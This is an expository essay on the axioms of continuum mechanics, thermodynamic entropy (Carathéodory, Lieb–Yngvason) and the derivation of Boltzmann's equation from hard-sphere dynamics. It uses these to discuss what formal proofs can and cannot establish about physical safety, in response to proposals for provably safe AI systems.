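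The choice of axioms is also partly free. In 1963 Noll derived the balance of momentum from the requirement that all observers agree on the balance of energy, however they move. For materials that store energy when deformed, *A Generalised Coleman-Noll Procedure and the Balance Laws of Hyper-Anelasticity* (Sadik and Yavari, 2025) derives the balance laws from the first and second laws of thermodynamics, with no assumption about observers. None of these systems determines whether the bar is made of steel or rubber.

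### The dispute over frame-indifference

Noll did put one general condition on constitutive laws. Frewer traces it to Robert Hooke, who realised in 1678 that a spring responds to a given force in the same way at the bottom of a mine as on a mountain. An experiment with a spring on a rotating table later led Siméon Poisson and Cauchy to extend the idea to rotation. In 1965 Truesdell and Noll made it a principle of nature, material frame-indifference, by which a material's response does not depend on the observer, even if the observer is spinning. If one observer's axes are turned by a rotation R relative to another's, their stresses and heat flows must be related by

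σ* = RσRᵀ and q* = Rq

so that everything looks turned and otherwise unchanged. The principle is useful because it cuts down the possible laws. It rules out a liquid whose internal friction depends on how fast it moves past the observer, for example, and allows one whose friction depends on how fast it deforms.

In 1972 Ingo Müller derived the stress and the heat flow in a gas from the Boltzmann equation, which treats the gas as colliding molecules. Both depended on the rotation of the frame of reference. Müller later illustrated the cause with electrons in a metal, and the same explanation works for a gas. A molecule flies straight between collisions, but its path curves relative to a spinning container. Molecules carrying heat from the hot end therefore arrive slightly to one side, so some heat flows at right angles to the temperature gradient.

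In ordinary air the effect is tiny. A molecule travels for roughly 0.15 billionths of a second between collisions, and in a drum turning a thousand times a second, its path bends by about two millionths of a radian in that time. At a millionth of atmospheric pressure, the time between collisions is a million times longer, and the path bends by almost two radians.

Truesdell replied in 1976 that derivations like Müller's depend on approximations and do not produce proper constitutive laws, so they imply nothing about the principle. William Hoover and colleagues considerably weakened this reply in 1981 by simulating the molecules of a dense fluid in a rotating disk, which avoided the disputed approximations. The heat flow departed from the standard law of conduction, as kinetic theory predicts. Felix Sharipov and Gilberto Kremer confirmed the effect for a rotating gas in 1995 with more precise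 calculations.

Ian Murdoch gave a better reply, which he retells in *A Personal Appreciation of Walter Noll* (2018). Müller's formulas contain the gas's spin relative to an inertial frame. All observers, even rotating ones, can agree on that spin, so a law that contains it satisfies the principle. Murdoch wrote to Noll to ask whether he had misunderstood, and Noll answered in November 1983 that he fully agreed with Murdoch. Müller never accepted this. *Covariance and objectivity in mechanics and turbulence* (2016) reports that Müller came to attribute the frame dependence to the balance equations for stress and heat flow, not to the constitutive theory.

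Murdoch's reading preserves the principle of frame-indifference but gives up a conclusion that many textbooks had drawn from it, that stress cannot depend on spin at all. That conclusion requires a different principle, that physically spinning a body only turns its stresses, and Murdoch thinks physicists should discard it. Spinning a body accelerates it, whereas watching it from a spinning frame does not. The dependence on spin is too small to notice in most materials, but this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the axioms.

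In 2002 Ronald Rivlin called Noll's treatment of frame-indifference and material symmetry "seriously erroneous on both physical and mathematical grounds", arguing that it would force every material with memory to behave the same way in all directions. Albrecht Bertram and Bob Svendsen answered in 2004 that Rivlin's own version was essentially equivalent to Noll's. Rivlin had earlier objected to Noll's definition of a fluid. Murdoch traces that objection to the use of a formula outside the set of deformations for which it was defined. Rivlin repeated the argument after Murdoch had pointed this out. A formal proof would have had to state that set explicitly.

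Leslie Woods published *Frame-indifferent kinetic theory* in 1983, and *Non-relativistic transport from frame-indifferent kinetic theory* (2024) returns to the subject. *Rejection of the principle of material frame indifference* (2017) proposes replacing the principle with a weaker one that covers only observers in steady relative motion. Frewer nevertheless finds broad agreement that the principle is a reasonable approximation for solids and ordinary dense fluids, but not for rarefied gases, polymer solutions or models of turbulence. A verifier can use the principle if the world model includes these limits, which were absent from Truesdell and Noll's 1965 statement of it.

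### The Coleman–Noll procedure

Coleman and Noll (1963), in *The thermodynamics of elastic materials with heat conduction and viscosity*, used the second law of thermodynamics to rule out constitutive laws that would violate it. They took temperature and entropy for granted, although both need axioms of their own. The second law is usually expressed for continuous materials as the Clausius–Duhem inequality, under which the rate of change of entropy in any portion of matter is at least the rate of heat inflow divided by temperature.

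The procedure is easiest to follow for a bar. Let θ be the temperature, g its gradient along the bar, q the heat flow and s the entropy per unit volume. The free energy ψ is the energy per unit volume minus θ times s. A dot marks a rate of change. The second law, combined with the balance of energy, becomes

σε̇ − ψ̇ − sθ̇ − qg/θ ≥ 0

Now suppose someone proposes a material in which ψ, σ, s and q are all functions of ε, θ and g. The rate of change of ψ is then the sum of three terms, one for each variable, and the inequality turns into

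(σ − ∂ψ/∂ε) ε̇ − (s + ∂ψ/∂θ) θ̇ − (∂ψ/∂g) ġ − qg/θ ≥ 0

The decisive step is to hold the strain, temperature and gradient at chosen values while varying how fast they change. The brackets keep their values, because they depend only on ε, θ and g. If σ exceeded ∂ψ/∂ε by even 1 MPa in some state, a sufficiently fast compression from that state would make the first term so negative that nothing could offset it, and the material would violate the second law. The first bracket must therefore be zero, and the same argument applies to the other two. This leaves four results:

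- The stress is the derivative of the free energy with respect to strain.
- The entropy is minus its derivative with respect to temperature.
- The free energy does not depend on the temperature gradient.
- The product qg is never positive, so heat never flows from cold to hot.

The first two results connect measurements that look unrelated. Steel expands when heated, so a steel bar must cool when stretched quickly, by about a tenth of a degree at 100 MPa. If the stress also contains a friction term ηε̇, the procedure shows that η cannot be negative.

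Le Dret and Raoult apply the procedure to a much wider class of materials and use it to test existing laws. They conclude that the Oldroyd B law, a model of fluids that contain polymers, violates the second law whatever free energy one assigns to it. A law that differs from it only in how it treats the rotation of the fluid passes the mechanical part of the test with a very simple free energy.

A real bar also has to obey the balances of momentum and energy, so choosing the rates at will needs a justification. *Thermodynamics of MacMillan's liquid crystal model* (2025) gives the standard one, which is to adjust the body force and the heat supply at each point until both balances hold. The same freedom to choose forces made the axioms for particles too weak to exclude even a hovering brick. Coleman and Noll made this freedom useful, because the more processes a material might undergo, the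 more ways there are to detect a bad law.

Malmberg, in *On the Derivation of Thermodynamic Restrictions for Materials with Internal State Variables*, notes that critics object to this step because it requires forces and heating that vary arbitrarily inside the body. Others doubt the inequality itself. Rivlin (1973) outlines how to develop the theory of materials with memory from the first and second laws without using the inequality. Green and Naghdi, in *Supplement to "On Thermodynamics and the Nature of the Second Law"*, give an example in which a material that satisfies the inequality would make a perpetual motion machine possible. If they are right, the test admits some laws that it should exclude.

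The procedure allows some laws that no engineer would accept. If ψ = Eε²/2 and E is negative, the stress is still the derivative of the free energy, so the law passes, although it describes a bar that gets shorter when pulled. The procedure is still a good filter for proposed laws, and a world model should apply it. But a value such as E = 200,000 MPa can only be established by testing samples.

### What Hooke's law leaves out

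Hooke's law also doesn't specify the load at which it stops holding. At a load of 50 kilonewtons, it predicts that the steel bar stretches by 5 mm. But ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 MPa, which this bar reaches at 25 kilonewtons. At 50 kilonewtons, it may well break. The yield limit has to be measured separately, and it varies from bar to bar.

Suppose tests on many bars give an average yield limit of 280 MPa with a standard deviation of 20 MPa, and the results follow a bell curve. About one bar in fifteen then yields below the nominal 250 MPa. Engineers allow for this and much else with a safety factor. With a factor of 5/3, about what American codes use for a steel bar in tension, the permitted stress is 150 MPa and the permitted load is 15 kilonewtons.

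On the same bell curve, only one bar in 25 billion would yield below 150 MPa, but this figure is not credible because it extends the curve far beyond the range of the hundreds or thousands of tests to which it was fitted. Suppliers also deliver the wrong steel more often than once in 25 billion bars. The factor mostly guards against events that the curve leaves out, as a few changes to the bar show.

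| Condition of the bar | Stress | Yield limit |
|---|---|---|
| As designed, 15 kilonewtons | 150 MPa | 250 MPa |
| Load 20% too high | 180 MPa | 250 MPa |
| Also a weak batch, and rust takes 0.5 mm off each side | 222 MPa | 240 MPa |
| The same, but rust takes 1 mm off each side | 281 MPa | 240 MPa |

The bar holds under the first three conditions and yields under the last. A safety factor is therefore a shared reserve against overload, corrosion, poor steel and other problems. Engineers chose its size from experience and later from statistics, and could not have deduced it from the balance laws.

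The reserve does not protect against some failures. If someone stands the same bar on end and presses down on it, with both ends free to turn, it buckles sideways at about 410 newtons, roughly the weight of a twelve-year-old child. The stress is then 4 MPa, less than a thirtieth of the permitted value. Repeated loading can also crack a weld at stresses well below the yield limit. Hooke's law does not predict this, because it relates stress to strain in the same way on the millionth cycle as on the first. Engineers use separate rules for buckling and for fatigue, which is another instance of Wilson's patchwork.

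### The argument from bridges

Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably safe systems*, has cited bridges in reply to critics who doubt that proofs can establish much about the physical world. There are some five million bridges, many have stood for centuries, and failures are rare enough to make the news. He argues that engineers achieve this with precise design rules, equations and tables of material properties, and that they know where their models hold. One could encode the rules in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and require each new design to come with a proof that it follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

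Much of this is right. For the steel bar, the theorem would be that 15,000/100 ≤ 150. A real bridge needs thousands of such inequalities, and an engineer can get any of them wrong. An automatic check would catch these mistakes, as well as fraud in the calculations. Omohundro also accepts that engineers get their models and constants partly from experiments, and that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He aims to put accurate bounds on how likely failures are.

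But the theorem establishes only that the design obeys the rules. The evidence that the bridge will stand comes from tests on samples and from the record of earlier bridges. A bridge can obey the rules and still collapse, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State did in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of much stronger winds, but a wind of about 19 metres per second set the deck twisting until it tore itself apart. The design rules of the time did not cover this motion, so a valid proof that the bridge complied with them would not have prevented the collapse.

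The record of existing bridges is also limited as evidence about AI because it comes from people who were trying to build good bridges. Critics of Omohundro's argument point out that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agrees that present practice would not withstand a capable adversary, and he wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. Such proofs would need a model of how bridges fail as well as a formal copy of the rules, because the rules leave out whatever no ordinary designer would have done.

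A design can comply with the rules and still be unsafe even if nobody intends harm. Human designers tend to round up, reuse proportions that have worked before and add steel where something looks thin, and these habits have contributed to the good safety record. A program that searches for the cheapest design satisfying the written rules will remove every margin that the rules do not require. If the rules limited only stress, the program could replace a stout column with the 10 mm bar, which buckles under a child's weight, and correctly prove that the stress is within the limit.

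## Entropy and the second law

When Coleman and Noll used the second law to rule out material laws, they assumed that every piece of matter has an entropy. The classical statements of the second law do not mention entropy. Rudolf Clausius held that no process can have as its sole result the passage of heat from a colder body to a hotter one. Lord Kelvin and Max Planck held that no process can have as its sole result that a body cools and work is done. It took well over a century to derive a measurable entropy from these prohibitions without gaps in the argument, but the resulting theory is probably the most successful axiomatization in physics.

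Jos Uffink's *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* describes how confused the subject was. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to clarify the second law, but its 1891 report settled nothing. Truesdell tried seven times in thirty years to follow Clausius's argument, and called thermodynamics "a dismal swamp of obscurity". Much of the difficulty is that "heat" and "hotter" are hard to define without already having a theory of heat.

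### Carathéodory's principle

Constantin Carathéodory was the first mathematician to attempt a rigorous theory, in 1909. He considered only equilibrium states, in which a system left alone no longer changes, and asked which of them a system can reach from which others by adiabatic processes. These are processes inside an insulating container, where one can affect the contents only by moving the walls. (A stirrer counts as part of the walls.)

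Slowly moving the piston in an insulated cylinder of gas changes the gas's volume and energy together, and slowly moving it back restores both. Stirring the gas adds energy at a fixed volume, and no adiabatic process can remove that energy and return the gas to its original volume. From any state, the gas therefore cannot adiabatically reach a state with the same volume and less energy, however small the difference. Carathéodory took as his version of the second law that arbitrarily close to any state of a system there are states that the system cannot reach from it adiabatically. Since experiments have finite precision, he also required a small region around each of these states to be unreachable.

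The heat dQ that a system takes in during a small, slow change is its gain in energy minus the work that the moving walls do on it. The total heat depends on the route, so a state does not contain a definite amount of heat. Carathéodory proved that for a class of systems he called simple, there are two functions of the state, T and S, with

dQ = T dS

Here T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy. In a slow adiabatic change dQ is zero, so the entropy stays constant. Max Born pointed out in 1921 that for a system with only two coordinates, such as a gas in a cylinder, such functions exist for purely mathematical reasons. The principle is needed to guarantee that they exist for systems with three or more coordinates, such as two gases in thermal contact, each with its own piston.

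Planck called Carathéodory's approach an "artificial and unnecessary complication" and objected that no experiment can examine arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of a state. Uffink considers this unfair, because Planck's own calculus also assumes that states form a continuum. Planck's better objection was that Carathéodory's principle does not determine which way processes run. The principle also holds in a world where people can turn heat completely into work but can never turn work into heat, and in a world with no irreversible processes at all. Carathéodory conceded in 1925 that one has to learn the direction from experience.

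Truesdell repeated a joke against Carathéodory's principle, crediting it to someone called Walter. A student announces a perpetual motion machine, and his professor tells him to come back when he has found a state with a neighbourhood he can reach entirely by adiabatic paths. The complaint is that the mathematics hides the physics. Peter Landsberg partly answered it by showing that, for simple systems, any violation of Carathéodory's principle would also violate Kelvin's.

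The proof also had a gap, which Bernstein found in 1960. Because the principle concerns the immediate surroundings of each state, it guarantees an entropy function only there, and these local functions may not fit together. A path through the states can then lead down at every step and still return to its start, as on M. C. Escher's staircase. A verifier that checks only small steps can make the same mistake, because showing that a quantity never increases locally proves nothing unless the quantity has a single value at each state.

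### The order of states

Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, closed these gaps by starting from a ranking of states. They write X ≺ Y if some device, of any kind, can change a system from state X to state Y, provided that the device returns to its initial state and nothing else changes except the height of a weight. The process can be violent, such as smashing the system with a hammer and putting it back together, as long as the system ends in equilibrium.

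They assume six things about this relation:

- Reflexivity: X ≺ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z.
- Consistency: if X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then the two systems side by side can go from (X, Y) to (X′, Y′).
- Scaling: if X ≺ Y, the same holds for half, double or any other multiple of the system.
- Splitting: dividing a system into two portions in the same state, or reuniting them, is possible in both directions.
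- Stability: if X can turn into Y with the help of arbitrarily small amounts of other matter, then X ≺ Y.

If X can turn into Y with the help of an auxiliary system that ends in its original state Z, then X can also turn into Y without it. The proof of this cancellation law combines several of the axioms. If X is divided into a thousand equal portions, a thousandth of Z is enough to help turn the first into a portion of Y. That piece of Z is then back in its original state and can help with the next portion, and so on through all thousand. The same argument works with a millionth of Z, or any smaller fraction, so by stability X can turn into Y with no help.

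The six assumptions don't rule out any process. A world in which every state can turn into every other satisfies them, and its entropy is constant. To get an entropy function, Lieb and Yngvason also need comparability, which means that for any two states of the same system, at least one can turn into the other. This has to hold both for a system in one piece and for a system in two separately prepared portions.

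### Measuring entropy with hot and cold water

Choose two reference states, X₀ and X₁, such that X₀ can turn into X₁ but not the reverse. Lieb and Yngvason define the entropy of a state X as the largest λ for which a fraction 1 − λ of the system in state X₀ and a fraction λ in state X₁ can together turn into X:

S(X) = sup { λ : ((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X }

Let X₀ be a kilogram of water at 0 °C, X₁ a kilogram at 100 °C, and X a kilogram at 50 °C. Assume that warming a kilogram of water by one degree always takes 4.19 kilojoules. How much of a kilogram can start as X₁ if the rest starts as X₀ and the whole must end as X?

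| Hot share λ | Temperature after simple mixing | Energy to add or remove to reach 50 °C | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 °C | add 42 kJ | yes, by stirring |
| 0.50 | 50 °C | none | yes |
| 0.53 | 53 °C | remove 13 kJ | yes, with a good engine |
| 0.539 | 53.9 °C | remove 16 kJ | only in the limit of a perfect engine |
| 0.60 | 60 °C | remove 42 kJ | no |

In the middle rows, the energy cannot leave as heat, because only the weight may change. Instead of mixing the water, one has to run an engine between the hot and cold portions and let it raise the weight until both portions are at 50 °C. For a substance with constant heat capacity, the entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the absolute temperature, so the limit is

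λ = ln(323.15/273.15) / ln(373.15/273.15) = 0.168/0.312 ≈ 0.54

Water with an entropy of one half is at 46 °C. A perfect engine running between equal portions of hot and cold water leaves both at that temperature. Engineers' steam tables, which rest on measured heat capacities, give the same figure.

If the relation satisfies the six axioms and comparability, then one state can turn into another exactly when its entropy, λ, is no higher than the other's. Conversely, any theory with such an entropy implicitly contains all seven assumptions. The entropy is unique except for its unit and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Starting from different reference states, or using a completely different method, must therefore give the same function after converting the unit and zero point.

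Lieb and Yngvason then show that entropy can be measured in matching units for all systems, so that the entropies of separate systems add up. If two tanks interact through an engine of any kind, the sum of their entropies determines which outcomes the engine can produce. Without this additivity, engineers would need new steam tables for every new type of engine. Temperature appears only at the end, where 1/T is the rate at which entropy rises with energy at fixed volume.

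These results do better on the three questions about axioms than particle mechanics does. The rule for water satisfies the six axioms and comparability, so together they are consistent. They also determine the entropy once someone has established which processes are possible, although they don't determine the heat capacity of water. As for truth, the existence of entropy links measurements that seem unrelated. Given the heat needed to boil a kilogram of water and the volume of the steam, it implies that a pressure drop of 3.6 kilopascals lowers the boiling point by one degree. Water does boil one degree cooler about 300 metres up a mountain. Lieb and Yngvason note that Newton's law of gravitation and Maxwell's laws of electricity have measurable corrections, whereas nobody has found a reproducible violation of the second law, however small.

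### Comparability as a physical assumption

Earlier authors, including Robin Giles in 1964, took comparability as an axiom. Lieb and Yngvason did not find it physically obvious, and they spent most of their paper deriving it from other assumptions. Comparability fails for the water, for example, if the only possible operations are stirring and letting heat flow, and nobody can build an engine. In that case, 460 grams of cold water and 540 grams of hot water cannot become a kilogram at 50 °C, because there is no way to remove the surplus energy, and the kilogram at 50 °C cannot separate into hot and cold portions. Neither state can turn into the other, so no single entropy function describes what is possible. The six axioms and Clausius's prohibition all hold in this world, which Lieb and Yngvason call a world of thermometers.

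Their derivation begins with simple systems, which have one energy coordinate and at least one mechanical coordinate, such as volume. It assumes that two portions of a substance can combine into a single body whose energy and volume are the sums of theirs, so the states a gas can reach from a given state form a convex region in the plane of energy and volume, with no dents in its edge. It also assumes that at least one irreversible process starts from every state.

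The decisive assumption is that the edge of the region has a single tangent at X, with a slope given by the pressure, and that this slope satisfies the Lipschitz condition as the state varies. The Lipschitz condition, which the force on Norton's dome violates, ensures that only one edge curve passes through each state. The edges of two regions therefore cannot cross, so one region contains the other, and one of the two states can turn into the other.

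Comparing separate portions requires five more axioms, about thermal contact. The main idea is to connect two systems with something like a copper thread, so that they share a temperature and behave as one simple system. One of the five axioms requires that for every state, there are two others that share a temperature, one with more entropy than the original state and one with less. A gas satisfies this axiom because it can have a small or a large volume at the same temperature. A thermometer doesn't, because its energy alone determines its state, and neither does water if we ignore its slight expansion. Water has an entropy only because engines that contain a gas or steam can work between its hot and cold portions.

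By their own count, Lieb and Yngvason need 15 axioms for what textbooks present as one law, and each axiom is a claim that somebody can test or dispute. They do not rely on comparability when chemical reactions are involved. Both ice and a cold mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can turn into hot water, but getting from the ice to the gases requires splitting water molecules. If no process did that, and none led from the cold gases to ice, the two states would not be comparable. Whether a single number can rank a set of states therefore depends on which processes exist, and the same doubt arises when people try to rank outcomes for human beings.

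### A limit on every machine

The second law provides something that Tegmark and Omohundro want from proofs about AI, a limit that holds however intelligent the designer is. Surround a system by air at temperature T₀, and let U₀ and S₀ be its energy and entropy once it has reached that temperature. No machine can extract more work from it than

(U − U₀) − T₀(S − S₀)

A kilogram of water at 50 °C in a room at 20 °C has 126 kilojoules more energy than it would have at room temperature. The formula limits the work obtainable from this energy to 6 kilojoules. An engineer can apply this limit without knowing anything about the machine that extracts the work.

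The limit is only as reliable as the description of the system. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can appear stable in a container for years, and its energy and volume seem to describe it completely. But Lieb and Yngvason note that adding a piece of platinum, or even walking too briskly across the laboratory, can make the gases react. The reaction releases at least 240 kilojoules for every two grams of hydrogen. A bound that left out the reaction would be mathematically correct but would not cover the states the mixture can reach by reacting.

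The second law also does not rule out most of what people fear. It permits an explosion in a closed container, because the explosion raises the entropy. The law limits how much work a machine can do, but a poison or a false alarm can do great harm with very little work. A safety specification has to exclude these harms in some other way.

### The arrow of time

Uffink argues that the second law has nothing to do with the arrow of time, although physicists often cite it to explain why cups break and do not reassemble. Classical thermodynamics defines entropy only for equilibrium states, which by definition do not change unless something disturbs them. The claim that a system left to itself will settle into equilibrium is a separate assumption that does not follow from the second law.

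Uffink also regards Lieb and Yngvason's formulation as symmetric in time. The six order axioms and comparability do have this symmetry. If every possible change from X to Y is replaced by one from Y to X, all seven assumptions still hold, and the negative of the original entropy is a valid entropy for the reversed changes.

Lieb and Yngvason accept much of this. In their view, the existence of entropy has more to do with comparability and reversible processes than with irreversibility. They find the content of the old prohibitions in the axiom that every state is the starting point of some irreversible process. Together with the other axioms for simple systems, this axiom implies that no adiabatic process can take energy out of a gas and leave its volume unchanged.

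But for an ordinary gas that axiom also holds in the reversed film, because every state is the end of some irreversible process as well as the beginning of one. The assumption about combining portions is a better answer to Uffink. When dense gas and thin gas combine, they form a uniform gas. In the reversed film, the uniform gas separates into dense and thin portions, and uniting them again is impossible, which violates the assumption. So the full set of axioms distinguishes the two directions of time, but only because Lieb and Yngvason included an observed fact about mixing. Explaining that fact would require deriving it from the motion of particles.

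Uffink's first point limits what can be proved from the second law. X ≺ Y means that some process leads from X to Y, not that one will occur or how soon. The second law can therefore support a proof that something never happens, but not a proof that a reactor will cool down within an hour. That proof also requires laws about how fast heat flows, which contain measured constants.

### Two entropies outside equilibrium

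Most of the matter in the universe may not be in equilibrium. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) concluded that their entropy does not generally extend to such matter. They found instead a pair of entropies for each non-equilibrium state. The lower one, S₋, is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state from which one can produce the given state. The upper one, S₊, is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state into which it can turn.

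Their example is a pair of identical copper blocks joined by a thin layer that conducts heat slowly. One block is at 0 °C and the other is at 100 °C. On the same scale as before, the entropy is 0 when both blocks are at 0 °C and 1 when both are at 100 °C. If the only possible operations are rubbing and heat conduction, one can produce this state by starting with both blocks at 0 °C and rubbing one, so S₋ is 0. Left alone, the blocks settle at 50 °C, so S₊ is 0.54.

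If one can separate the blocks and run a perfect engine between them, they end at 46 °C and both entropies become exactly 0.5. If the blocks cannot be separated, heat leaks through the layer while the engine runs, and a gap remains whenever heat takes time to pass between the engine and the blocks.

Lieb and Yngvason proved that a single entropy exists if and only if all the states are comparable. Comparability requires that adiabatic processes can turn every non-equilibrium state into some equilibrium state and back. They consider it "highly implausible" that this holds in general, though they have no rigorous proof that it fails. If a state depends strongly on a flow of heat, one would have to switch the flow on and off reversibly. The assumption is reasonable where each small region is close to equilibrium, because one can then add up the entropies of the regions. They doubt that entropy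 means anything for an exploding bomb, since nobody can produce the same state twice.

Others have tried to keep a single entropy. Elias Gyftopoulos and Gian Paolo Beretta define it through the maximum work extractable from a state, and assume comparability for all states as part of the second law. Lieb and Yngvason show that this entropy always lies between S₋ and S₊. If comparability fails, it can also depend on the surroundings used to measure the work. *A definition of thermodynamic entropy valid for non-equilibrium states and few-particle systems* (2014) proposes a definition that could also apply to systems much too small for classical thermodynamics.

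The pair of entropies is still useful for safety, because replacing S with S₋ in the formula for work gives an upper limit that holds without comparability. However, the limit can be very loose. Suppose each copper block weighs a kilogram, the room is at 20 °C, and an engineer knows only about rubbing and conduction. The maximum work calculated from the two entropies is between 1 and 39 kilojoules. If the blocks are separable, the true figure is just under 4 kilojoules. A verifier that has to be cautious would use 39, and might reject a safe design.

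### Systems that cannot be scaled

The scaling and splitting axioms fail for some systems even in equilibrium. Unlike two glasses of water, two suns cannot combine into a larger system with the same properties, because gravity acts between all parts of a star and compresses a heavier one more. *Recent Progress in the Definition of Thermodynamic Entropy* (2014) gives two other examples, an insulating material in an electric field and small systems in which effects at the walls matter. At the scale of single molecules, the notion of an equilibrium state with a definite energy and volume no longer applies.

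Lieb and Yngvason (2014), in *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems*, found a way around the problem for large systems. They couple the non-extensive system to an ordinary one whose entropy they already know, such as a tank of water, and define the system's entropy by how much the water's entropy has to change to compensate for a change in the system. The resulting entropies are still additive. But the proof requires comparability for all the systems together, which they now have to assume because their derivation of it depends on properties of ordinary systems. Without comparability, they again get an upper and a lower entropy.

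The same difficulty remains in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), a review that compares the axioms with the statistical definition of entropy. Statistical entropy is based on the number of particle arrangements compatible with a state. When distant parts of a system are correlated, the number of arrangements of the whole is not the product of the numbers for the parts. The statistical entropy may then satisfy the axioms only approximately, with an error that vanishes for very large systems.

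### Learning and checking the order

Because the theory needs only a ranking of states, one can try to learn the ranking from data. *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (2025) describes an imaginary device, the Lieb–Yngvason machine, which receives two states and indicates whether the first can turn into the second. The aim is to train a neural network to do this from data about particles, with no prior knowledge of thermodynamics. The axioms then provide a test. If the network indicates that A can turn into B and B into C, but not A into C, it has made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing whether A can actually turn into C. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a network could satisfy every axiom and still rank the states wrongly.

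*A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) uses a proof assistant to formalize a theorem about telling apart two kinds of quantum state when one has many copies. In the original work, this theorem leads to a "second law" for converting quantum states into one another, but the formalization does not include that law. It also leaves a short list of standard facts from quantum theory unproved, marking them with the keyword "sorry" so that Lean accepts them as true.

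## From atoms to fluids

Lieb and Yngvason had to assume that dense gas and thin gas become uniform when they combine. Engineers have to measure the viscosity of air and the stiffness of steel. In principle, all of this follows from the motion of atoms. If mathematicians could derive it, a world model would need to assume only the laws for atoms. In his sixth problem, Hilbert asked for such a derivation of continuous matter from atoms, and mathematicians have come closest with gases.

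Quanta Magazine (2025) distinguishes three descriptions of a gas. In the most detailed one, every molecule obeys Newton's laws. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, so nobody can use this description directly. The second is statistical and uses Boltzmann's equation to describe the share of molecules at each position and velocity. In the coarsest description, the gas is a continuous fluid with a density, a velocity and a temperature at every point. It obeys the Euler equations if friction is negligible, and the Navier–Stokes equations otherwise. Physicists regard these as three views of the same thing. Proving it requires deriving Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws, and then the fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation. Mathematicians were stuck on the first step for most of a century.

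### Boltzmann's equation

The simplest model of a gas consists of identical hard spheres, which fly straight until two of them touch and then rebound without losing energy. Let f(t, x, v) be the density of spheres with position x and velocity v at time t. It changes because the spheres move and because collisions alter their velocities. Boltzmann wrote this in 1872 as

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = gain − loss

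The loss term counts collisions in which a sphere with velocity v hits a sphere with another velocity w and changes velocity. It is proportional to f(v) f(w), summed over all w and all angles of impact. The gain term counts collisions that leave a sphere with velocity v, and contains the product of f at the two velocities before impact.

Multiplying the densities is correct only if the two spheres are independent, just as the chance of a double six is 1/36 only if neither die affects the other. Collisions destroy this independence, because after two spheres collide, the path of one carries information about the path of the other. The error stays small unless the two meet again, directly or through a chain of other spheres, which mathematicians call a recollision.

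In the mid-twentieth century, Harold Grad specified the conditions under which recollisions should become negligible. In the Boltzmann–Grad scaling, a box of side 1 contains N spheres of diameter ε, and N grows as ε shrinks so that Nε² stays constant. Collisions remain equally frequent, because a sphere that travels a distance of 1 sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of πε² and hits roughly πNε² others. But the spheres' total volume is proportional to Nε³, which tends to zero. If Nε² = 1 and ε is a thousandth, there are a million spheres, and they fill 0.05% of the box. If ε is a millionth, there are a trillion, and they fill 0.00005%.

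### Lanford's theorem

Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that hard spheres follow Boltzmann's equation in this limit for at least a short time. The proof assumes that the spheres start at random, independently of one another except that they may not overlap. As N grows, the share of spheres in any given range of positions and velocities becomes almost certain to match the equation's solution.

The proof covers only a fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions, so most spheres have not yet hit anything when the theorem stops applying. *From Newton to Boltzmann* (Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier, 2012) completed the details of the argument and also covered spheres that repel each other at short range, but the time limit remained.

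Lanford wrote the state of the gas as an infinite sum over possible collision histories, and his estimates show that the sum converges only for short times. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, illustrate the difficulty with a related method for solving Boltzmann's equation itself. With some exaggeration, they compare it to solving

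df/dt = f²

If f starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In Boltzmann's equation, the losses largely offset the gains, but an estimate that only bounds the size of each term does not account for this.

Lanford's theorem cannot be applied repeatedly, with each application starting where the last one ended, because it requires the spheres to be independent at the start. By the end of the first short interval, some of them have collided and are no longer independent.

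### Loschmidt's objection

In 1876, Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann's theory because Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, whereas Boltzmann's equation implies that the entropy, the integral of −f log f over all positions and velocities, never decreases. It seemed impossible to derive a law with a direction in time from laws without one. Bodineau and colleagues write that Lanford demonstrated that there is no contradiction.

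The direction comes from the starting condition. The spheres are independent before they collide and correlated afterwards. If every velocity were reversed at once, the spheres would retrace their paths and the entropy would fall. Boltzmann's equation would also fail, because spheres about to collide would be correlated in exactly the way needed to undo their previous collision. Mixing therefore follows from the mechanics of particles and an assumption about how they start. A proof that leaked gas will not flow back into its cylinder has to make the same assumption, and it would show only that a return is extremely improbable, not impossible.

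### Past the first collision

Almost fifty years after Lanford's theorem, *Long time derivation of Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) removed the theorem's time limit. It proves that if Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution up to some time, the gas follows that solution up to that time, however long that is.

The proof divides time into layers, each short enough for a version of Lanford's method. At the end of each layer, it separates spheres that are still effectively independent from small groups that earlier collisions have correlated. The method can then start again from the independent spheres. For the correlated groups, the proof traces the history of collisions back through all the earlier layers and shows that such histories are too improbable to matter.

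Each history becomes a diagram, which they call a molecule, with a node for every collision and a line for every flight between collisions. Correlated spheres produce closed loops in the diagram. A loop is improbable because a sphere has to hit a particular target of width ε after a detour, so it should multiply the probability of the history by some power of ε. On the other hand, there are many diagrams with loops. With *m* nodes and ρ loops, their number is at most

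Cᵐ m^ρ

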